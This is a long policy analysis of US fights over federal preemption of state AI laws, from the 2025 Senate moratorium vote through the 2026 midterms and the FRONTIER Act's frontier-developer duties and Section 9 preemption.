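If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the amendment would have had 50 votes and failed. Cruz would also have had 50 votes for the compromise, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie. Cruz later said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out.

The vote might have been less close than that, because Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also sponsored the amendment to strike the moratorium. With their votes, opponents could have reached 52 without Blackburn. But Blackburn was already leading the amendment when they sponsored it, and they might have accepted the compromise if she had stood by it.

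On the narrow count, all four of the original Republican opponents were needed, and their reasons varied. Paul objected to federal overreach and wanted states free to experiment. Hawley had attacked large technology firms for years. Blackburn spoke about children and musicians. Her vote gets the most attention because it changed last, but it would not have been enough if Paul had supported the moratorium.

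### Children, musicians and Big Tech

Child safety probably did more than any other argument to bring Blackburn back to the opposition. She had long worked on children's safety online, and she said in her statement that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her son's death, warned that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

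The compromise is evidence that child safety mattered. Cruz needed votes, so he offered exemptions for laws protecting children and artists. He offered none for laws on catastrophic risk, presumably because no senator whose vote he needed demanded one.

But Blackburn also had reason to protect musicians. The music industry is an important constituency in Tennessee, and the ELVIS Act was at greater risk than most child safety laws. If child safety groups had stayed silent, she might still have abandoned the deal for that reason, but she would have had far fewer allies telling her that the exemption would fail.

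Populists were also pressuring Blackburn. Woolf reports that the compromise floundered after Steve Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. On his show, Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis attacked a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and content creators. Because populists were using a child safety argument and child safety groups were complaining about Big Tech, nobody can now tell which of them changed Blackburn's mind that Monday.

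Populists also helped in ways that child safety groups probably could not. Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". He told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If Trump had publicly demanded the moratorium, some Republicans might have given way. However, Davis's account of advising Trump depends on his own word, and Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

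Thierer blamed "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans, which he called "the differentiating factor". His view deserves some credence because he had followed the idea from the beginning. But it is also convenient for him, since his proposal lost and this explanation blames his opponents' feelings rather than the proposal. Still, distrust of technology firms explains why a promise to protect children failed to satisfy people who assumed that the companies' lawyers would find a way around it.

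### Governors, consumer advocates and the Byrd Rule

The states' rights argument gave Republicans a respectable way to oppose the White House. A majority of Republican governors had signed Sanders' letter, so a senator who voted against the moratorium could claim to be defending the party's officials. Without that argument, opponents would probably have lost Paul's vote, and other Republicans would have found it harder to join them.

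Officials who defended state power usually also said what they wanted to use it for. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the provision "federal overreach" and complained that Texas could not enforce its new law against AI-generated child pornography. A U.S. senator who heard this could have been persuaded by concern for Texas's rights, its children or both.

Consumer protection was Cantwell's main argument. After the vote she said senators had agreed that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Democrats supplied 47 of the 51 votes needed, but they would almost certainly have opposed the moratorium anyway because it was part of Trump's budget bill. The consumer argument probably mattered more for building ties between the parties. Cantwell and Blackburn had held a joint event with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee on 18 June, according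 to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn therefore already had a Democrat to work with when she abandoned Cruz.

Budget procedure helped both supporters and opponents of the moratorium. Without reconciliation, the moratorium would have needed 60 votes, including at least seven Democrats, which it had no chance of getting. But the Byrd Rule also required Cruz to tie the moratorium to funding, and Axios (2025) reports that this backfired when groups warned that states could lose their share of the $42 billion. Senators from rural states then had a reason to worry even if they had no interest in AI. The parliamentarian let the provision stay, so the Byrd Rule did not defeat it directly.

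The moratorium's defeat also depended on the narrow Republican majority. With 57 Republicans, Cruz could have lost four of their votes and still won comfortably. The small majority let a few senators defeat the White House's preferred policy, but it does not explain why they wanted to.

Most of the national security arguments came from the moratorium's supporters, who lost. Cruz told Republicans that a vote to remove the moratorium would be "a massive gift to communist China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and Lutnick said the moratorium would help companies build technology for the military. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, replied that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". The argument about competing with China is therefore less powerful than it looked earlier,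 because conservatives can want to beat China and still reject a policy they think harms children or rewards firms they distrust.

People who worry about catastrophic risk also campaigned, but seem to have had less influence on the deciding votes. The Alliance for Secure AI bought advertisements reminding conservatives that Cruz himself had warned about AI "going rogue". Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the *New York Times* (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The coalition letter about the compromise, which Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed, was almost entirely about children, artists and consumers.

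### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the Senate's 99-1 vote to remove the moratorium reflected how unpopular unregulated AI is among voters and legislators (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). However, many of the 99 senators had supported the moratorium or were willing to accept some version of it.

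Cruz voted to strike his own provision. He blamed outside interests for the deal's collapse and urged the Senate to remove the moratorium, according to a Politico report cited by Tech Policy Press. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". At that point Republicans gained nothing by defending the moratorium, and a recorded vote to keep it would have helped their opponents at the next election.

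Other senators among the 99 also had mixed views. John Cornyn of Texas had been concerned about the moratorium's effect on his state's law but was reluctant to regulate AI federally. Todd Young of Indiana apparently wanted a shorter moratorium, lasting until the end of Trump's term, to push Congress into writing national rules. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, but his vote is also hard to interpret because he opposed the whole budget bill.

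The real opposition was probably in the low fifties, made up of the Democrats and about half a dozen Republican senators. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, came close to admitting this when he said in his victory statement that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Guthrie promised to try again, and supporters of preemption made a new attempt before the end of the year.

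### Blocking and building coalitions

The vote created no frontier safety provision, so it achieved nothing directly on the five-grade scale, but it preserved states' freedom to legislate. The Markup reports that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, and that California alone had 20 laws and 30 pending proposals at risk. A frontier safety law would have been especially exposed because it applies only to AI. States could have avoided the moratorium by refusing the $500 million, but if Cantwell was right about the broadband money, refusing would have cost them much more. California, New York and Illinois later passed frontier laws.

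Members of a coalition trying to block a proposal can have incompatible reasons for opposing it. They only have to agree that it is worse than the existing law, which stays in place if they win. A coalition trying to pass a law has to agree on a text, and anyone who dislikes one clause may prefer no law at all. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, made the same point after the vote. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said, and the harder question was what they did want (AI Now Institute).

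Opponents of the moratorium also needed only 51 senators, while enacting the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would normally require 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president's signature. Paul helped to save state laws in 2025 because he thought Washington should stay out of the matter, which makes him an unlikely supporter of a compulsory federal testing programme. He and Blackburn were allies against the moratorium, but in September 2026 he blocked an attempt to pass her Kids Online Safety Act.

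Winning this way can also make it harder to pass a law later. The IAPP commentary said Blackburn's reversal had frustrated the leaders of both commerce committees, and predicted that her children's safety and artists' rights bills would be much less likely to advance. Cruz and Blackburn eventually worked together again, meeting Trump in July 2026 to discuss a package of AI legislation that included the Kids Online Safety Act, but he did not give it his final endorsement.

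## Whether voters and elections reward these frames

Alexandra Reeve Givens attributed the moratorium's defeat to voters' dislike of unregulated AI. Most voters do want AI regulated, but an advocate choosing a frame also needs to know whether it persuades people who would otherwise oppose a rule, and whether it changes how anyone votes.

### Polls on regulation

A Gallup poll in September 2025 found that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The question did include a tradeoff, but it combined AI safety with data security, so someone who worried only about stolen bank details could agree.

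In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a University of Pennsylvania research group that does not campaign on AI, asked 1,330 people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *AI Topline* reports that 65 percent said too little and 8 percent too much. Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did, but 53 percent of Republicans also said too little. Even among the 84 respondents who felt very positive about AI, 43 percent said too little and 4 percent too much.

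In the same poll, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent said the states should, and the rest were unsure. That result is awkward for the coalition that defended state laws in 2025, though a person can want the federal government to lead and still oppose a ban on state laws while it does nothing.

Neither question mentioned children. Protecting children from AI is popular, but so is AI regulation in general, and the popularity of the first doesn't show that talking about children would add to the majority that already supports regulation.

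### Message tests

An experiment could test whether voters reward these frames. Researchers would describe the same bill to everyone in the sample, such as one requiring frontier models to be tested before release. They would then randomly assign each person to read either one argument for the bill, based on national security, child safety, corporate power, consumer protection or catastrophic risk, or no argument, as a control.

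No published randomised experiment appears to compare all five frames. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments come fairly close, but their reported results concern beliefs about AI's harms, not support for a bill. The messages tested by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues overlap only partly with these frames.

The comparison would need a large sample, because the differences are probably small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two messages when support is around *p*, researchers need about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people per message. If 65 percent support the bill and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points:

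16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 1,460

Testing five messages against a control group would require nearly 9,000 people. If a campaign tests five slogans on 1,000 people, one will usually score best, but quite possibly only by chance.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

The best recent experiment on regulation varied the policy and kept the argument fixed. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between packages of randomly combined features:

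1. The respondent read a short introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. The respondent saw two invented proposals for regulating AI in that field. Each aimed either to strengthen people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.
3. The respondent chose one and rated both on a seven-point scale.
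4. The respondent repeated this for three pairs in each field, or nine pairs in all.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the gap on either of the other features. This figure understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. If the whole gap comes from the other 57 percent, people choosing between safety and innovation picked safety about 60 percent of the time.

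Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. They also preferred that governments write the regulations rather than technology firms, which fits Hawley's refusal to let AI executives do so. But across the seven countries, people who distrusted technology firms were not significantly more likely to want AI regulated. This result is only a correlation, but it is a problem for populists who expect anger at the companies to produce support for regulation.

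Respondents preferred safety about as strongly for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace, so a military setting does not seem to make people put innovation first. The survey had no question about whether they would accept slower progress if China pulled ahead, so it does not test Cruz's argument against state laws.

In Entman's terms, a conjoint of this kind varies the remedy but not the problem, the cause or the moral judgement. It can show that people prefer a safety rule to an innovation rule, but not which message would persuade them to support the safety rule. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. A frame that makes AI seem riskier might therefore increase support for safety rules, but the researchers measured those perceptions and did not try to change them. The correlation could also arise because people who already like safety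 rules are more ready to call AI risky.

In the new experiment, left–right ideology made no difference to which proposals people chose. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, found that political alignment did matter for support for legal requirements. The experiment also found that highly educated, high-income professionals cared less than others about putting safety first. Most legislators belong to this group, which may be one reason public support turns into law so slowly.

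### The exit polls of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Gage reports the same combined figure, 56 percent, but for "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, the result does not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of engineered pandemics.

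Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites two polls in which AI ranked low among voters' concerns. In an October *New York Times* and Siena poll, fewer than 1 percent of the electorate chose AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, they ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Cato opposes most AI regulation, but it conducted neither poll.

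Both sets of figures can be right, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Someone who considers AI a major factor might still vote mainly on the cost of living. The Siena result is more discouraging for advocates because it suggests that few people would abandon their party over AI alone.

Pessimism about AI itself is widespread. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. The Cato Institute quotes lower state results of 58 percent in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi, so the two-thirds figure may be too high, or voters in other states may have been more pessimistic.

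*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by two survey researchers in The Conversation, suggests that AI might have affected some votes. It describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 48 percent of those who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition still predicted a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

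But this doesn't show that data centres changed the vote. Trump loudly supported data centres, so someone who had turned against him over prices or the war in Iran might have turned against data centres too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, yet predominantly voted Republican.

Democrats had several other advantages. They already led by 53 to 42 percent among likely voters in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. CBS News exit polls (2026) found voters unhappy with the economy, Trump's tariffs and the military action against Iran. The president's party also usually loses seats in a midterm, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes.

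### The records of the AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The two main super PAC networks were Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, and Public First, which wants them. AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and academics fund Guardrails Alliance, which tried to defeat candidates close to the industry.

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

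The general-election candidates whom Gage names show how much party mattered.

| Group supporting the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won | Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz | None named | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

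All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. That race should have been one of Public First's better chances if voters were rewarding support for AI regulation, but many of them may not have known which AI group backed which candidate.

All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, another populist group. Gage scores this as 11 out of 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different targets. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party.

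The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint combined, and $300,000 supporting Gomez's challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But this is only one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

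It is hard even to say how much the groups spent, because published totals count different things:

- $43.3 million is OpenSecrets' count of spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races by late June, in KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).
- $50.7 million is Sledge's figure for the two main networks in the primaries alone.
- $72.3 million is Gage's total up to 6 November. It covers only independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of it and their opponents $27.9 million.
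- $79 million is the total across 68 House and Senate seats from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites.
- $117 million is the sum of the two figures in NDTV Profit, more than $63 million for Public First by its own account and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These probably include spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.
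- More than $200 million is what the two networks had raised by the summer, according to CNBC (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* splits it into $125 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First.

By both Gage's and NDTV Profit's figures, the AI groups that wanted stricter rules outspent those that did not. Much of the money on the winning side also came from an AI company and its staff, which is missing from the popular account that voters defeated the AI industry's money.

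### What voters heard

Election results can show whether a frame works only if voters heard it. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that the AI groups' advertisements were so generic that they could have come from any campaign. One advertisement praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost often in the Illinois primaries in March, and that their advertising there seldom mentioned either industry. Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas Republican did not mention AI directly, but it used a version of the national security argument by promising investment in American technology to beat China.

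Democratic candidates talked about AI much more openly. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that 659 Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024, and that 387 attacked large technology firms. The article attributes the safety movement's success to talking about jobs, children's safety and data centres instead of extinction.

This is some evidence for the populist frame, because campaigns pay for polling and don't usually repeat messages they think are failing. It is weaker evidence that the frame won seats, because Democrats would have gained many of those seats with any reasonable message, and we can't see how the same candidates would have done if they had campaigned on catastrophic risk.

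Candidates on both sides of the argument over regulation used child safety language. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, said AI might cure cancer, "but it could also destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails. Such statements may encourage advocates, but they do not commit a politician to vote for any particular rule.

### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

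Two candidates had written frontier safety laws. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which makes AI companies publish information about their safeguards and report incidents. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target, and in an early advertisement the group warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

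Bores used the attack to raise his profile. In November 2025 he said the industry feared he would obstruct its "quest for unbridled control over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment" (Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). He still lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher.

Reported spending totals for this race also vary. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks. Fortune (2026) reports $27 million, which matches ynet's figures of $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The $19 million appears to include spending by allied groups, since Public First itself spent about $15 million.

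Bores's defeat is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulated, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". Bores had named almost the same concerns, so the race also doesn't show which frame voters preferred.

It might still frighten other state legislators considering a frontier AI bill, who now know that opponents spent $8 million to keep the author of one out of Congress. But the victory also lost Leading the Future some support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after the company's employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he would not give again.

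Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Wiener was already a well-known state senator, and San Francisco is one of the most Democratic cities in the country. His victory shows that a politician can sponsor a frontier AI law and still win an election, but voters may have chosen him for unrelated reasons.

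### Data centre ballot measures

The local votes on data centres avoid one of these problems, because a Republican could vote against the industry without voting for a Democrat. The industry won only one of the 41 measures, in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit instead reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

Some of the 40 measures banned or paused construction, while others only required approval or changed the zoning rules, as the Cato Institute points out. The 40 also include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. About half were in Ohio, so the measures don't represent the country as a whole. Even so, the results fit the polls. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 percent in Annenberg's poll early in the year to 61 percent in the summer, according to PBS. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose one in their community.

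In research described in The Conversation, opponents explained their views in their own words. The most common concerns were environmental damage (28 percent) and noise and other effects on quality of life (15 percent). Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the aim of the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill.

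## Whether exemptions for child safety laws leave frontier rules exposed

Supporters of preemption can exempt child safety laws and still stop states from regulating frontier developers. This can win over some of the parents and senators who helped defeat the moratorium, because most people who are angry about AI are not thinking about untested frontier models. Ted Cruz tried something close to this with the Cruz–Blackburn exemptions in 2025, but the wording looked unreliable and Marsha Blackburn backed out. More reliable wording might have kept her vote.

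### From the defence bill to the June 2026 trade

Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 through the annual defence bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as their second failure in Congress. Negotiators never agreed on a text, so nobody can say which state laws the measure would have exempted.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Section 8 directed White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules but not child safety protections. This exception limits only what the White House asks of Congress. The order has no such exception for the Justice Department task force that sues states, or for the threat to states' broadband funding. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it before any court ruled, according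 to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The exception did not help a Utah bill that combined child protection with frontier safety. HB 286, from the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan and to have a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". HB 286 had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. If the White House objected only to the frontier duties, it could have asked Fiefia to delete them and keep the rest.

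The White House's legislative framework, published on 20 March, proposed that states keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection but lose the power to regulate AI development. A law written specifically for chatbots might not count as a general law, so the framework may protect fewer child safety laws than the order's exception did. It would more clearly block state frontier safety laws, because rules about how a developer tests or secures a model regulate development. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

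In June the White House offered child safety campaigners new federal protections. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with senators to combine preemption with the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn led the work on the text. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the package would block state AI laws for three years and that free speech groups objected to it. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that it was "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

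The June trade is the best evidence that the worry about exemptions is justified. In 2025, Blackburn set the condition that Congress pass children's safety measures before blocking state laws. The trade would have met that condition, which did not cover frontier models. Reports of the trade did not mention a frontier safety provision either, although another 2026 draft from her office included mandatory AI evaluations. But Trump did not give the package his final endorsement in July, and the Kids Online Safety Act stalled in September.

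The table below sets these proposals beside two versions of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Child safety law | Consumer law | Frontier safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence bill attempt, late 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | No agreed text |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The White House may not ask Congress to preempt it, but could still sue | Open to lawsuits and funding threats | Open to lawsuits and funding threats |
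| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws stay | General laws stay | States lose power over AI development |
| White House trade, June 2026 | New federal laws; some state laws stay | Unclear | Three-year block |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stays, even where it places duties on developers | Stays, with limits on duties for developers | Permanent bar in three areas, with federal duties instead |
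| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Probably stays | Probably stays | Stays if stronger than the federal rule |

### The FRONTIER Act's federal duties

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a different exchange, in which states would give up their frontier rules and get federal ones in return. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

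Accounts differ on what the June draft would have done to existing state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of all three states that have them, and Trahan's office said it would "federalize" those laws.

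The sponsors narrowed the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. (The bill as printed gives the threshold as "10✖26", which would literally be 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms the intended figure.) The duties increase with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessment, no later than its release. It also has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control.
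- A large frontier developer also has to publish and follow a safety plan, and undergo the annual compliance audit. It normally has to send the government a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models every three months. A company counts as large if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also has to hire a licensed verifier to judge the plan itself.

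A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. Breaking the duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

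The definition of a large developer leaves a gap because a company must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing would not need a safety plan or an audit, and the bill would stop states from requiring them. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects to how the bill defines acceptable risk. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he points out that a developer may release a dangerous model if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks. A company with a product to sell will probably overestimate the benefits. A very large developer at least has a verifier reviewing its reasoning, and the verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours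 if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What Section 9 takes from the states

Section 9(b), which bars state transparency, audit and incident reporting rules, applies to "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. California could argue that its frontier law imposes nothing new because it predates the bill. But the bill also bars enforcement, and Trahan's office names California's law among the bill's targets.

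The bar covers published plans, incident reports and audits, but not whistleblower protection. It also does not expressly cover a state law that makes developers run their own tests before release, as long as the state does not require them to disclose the results or have an outsider check them. The bar therefore does not follow the five grades of frontier safety provision in order, and states might keep part of a strong power while losing weaker ones, though a court could still find implied preemption.

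Section 9(c) then lists what states may continue to do:

1. Enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.
2. Regulate how other companies and individuals use AI, including through consumer protection and privacy law, as long as this places no substantive duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.
3. Protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI, including through rules on sexual content, self-harm, age verification and parental controls.
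4. Set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

The clause for minors is unusually strong. Unlike the consumer clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it does not limit the duties a state can place on developers. It also does not require that a law avoid burdening AI disproportionately, the condition that ruined the 2025 compromise. California could keep its child safety audits for companion chatbots, and another state could probably require the developer of the underlying model to undergo one. A state could not stretch the clause very far, however. To defend a bioweapons audit on the ground that pathogens also kill children, it would have to show what the audit had in common with parental controls.

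Adults would get less protection than minors. Section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly limit that phrase to catastrophes. If a state required developers to report every case in which a chatbot gave dangerously wrong medical advice, it could keep the rule for minors under the clause that covers them, but might lose it for adults. Carson's warning that courts could apply the bar to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers therefore has some basis in the text.

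If Utah had passed Fiefia's HB 286, the FRONTIER Act would have preempted the bill's public safety plan requirement but left its child protection plan requirement in force. This is a concrete example of the outcome that critics of exemptions fear, except that a federal safety plan requirement would have replaced Utah's.

The federal replacement would also arrive late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, and the verifier would have six months to deliver its first report:

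6 + 12 + 6 = 24 months

That figure does not include the time between writing the rules and issuing the first licence. The simpler compliance audits would begin after about a year. Carson says the bar on state law would apply immediately and, unlike the June draft's freeze, would never expire. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That amendment would remove the gap and only require developers to keep obeying laws that already apply to them.

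### A state audit rule under both versions

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bar with floor preemption, which would displace only weaker state rules. Illinois has the most to gain because it is the only state whose frontier law requires outside audits.

A developer with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over 36 months counts as large but not very large. The federal bill requires it to have one outside audit a year, to check whether it followed its own plan. A state might also want an outsider to judge twice a year whether the plan is any good.

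Under the July version, the state could not enforce its rule. The developer could write a weak plan, follow it and pass its annual audit. The state's attorney general could choose to receive federal reports and sue over breaches of the federal duties, but following a weak plan might not breach any of them. This enforcement power still has some value if a future administration loses interest in enforcing those duties. Lori Trahan's office wrote of the June draft, in *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), that this power meant the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

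Under floor preemption, the state rule would stand because it only adds a stronger check. The developer would face up to three audits a year, or fewer if one auditor could do both jobs.

The comparison is harder for a very large developer, which already needs a licensed verifier to report on its plan at least every six months. If the state required a report every three months but accepted unlicensed auditors, the reports would be more frequent but perhaps less independent. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear whether a judge, a federal official or the state itself would decide if the state's rule was more protective overall. This matters because a company could suspend a strong state rule for years by litigating that question.

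### Conflicting rules and stronger rules

Industry's best argument for a single standard is that a company cannot obey contradictory laws. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA gave the example of states that require age verification while restricting the personal information a company needs to do it. States also define AI products differently, and Schruers said the cost of keeping track of these laws falls hardest on small businesses.

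This is a real problem, but his example concerns child safety and privacy law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. The bill would preempt three states' frontier laws, which place their heaviest duties on a few very rich companies. The exemptions therefore protect the laws politicians like best, even though the frontier laws conflict less.

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, told the same panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption could then handle cases where a company could not obey both federal and state law. His approach would give industry one practical standard if Congress matched the strictest state. But the strictest state can change every year, and a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a single state legislature could raise the standard for the whole country. Butler might consider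 that an advantage, but Schruers would presumably object that companies would still face a patchwork of state laws on top of the federal one.

Fiefia would divide regulation by subject, with only catastrophic risks going to the federal government. In November 2026 governors recommended a similar division between state consumer rules and federal action on large-scale risks. This makes practical sense because a state attorney general can investigate a chatbot that cheats local customers, but is poorly placed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear device.

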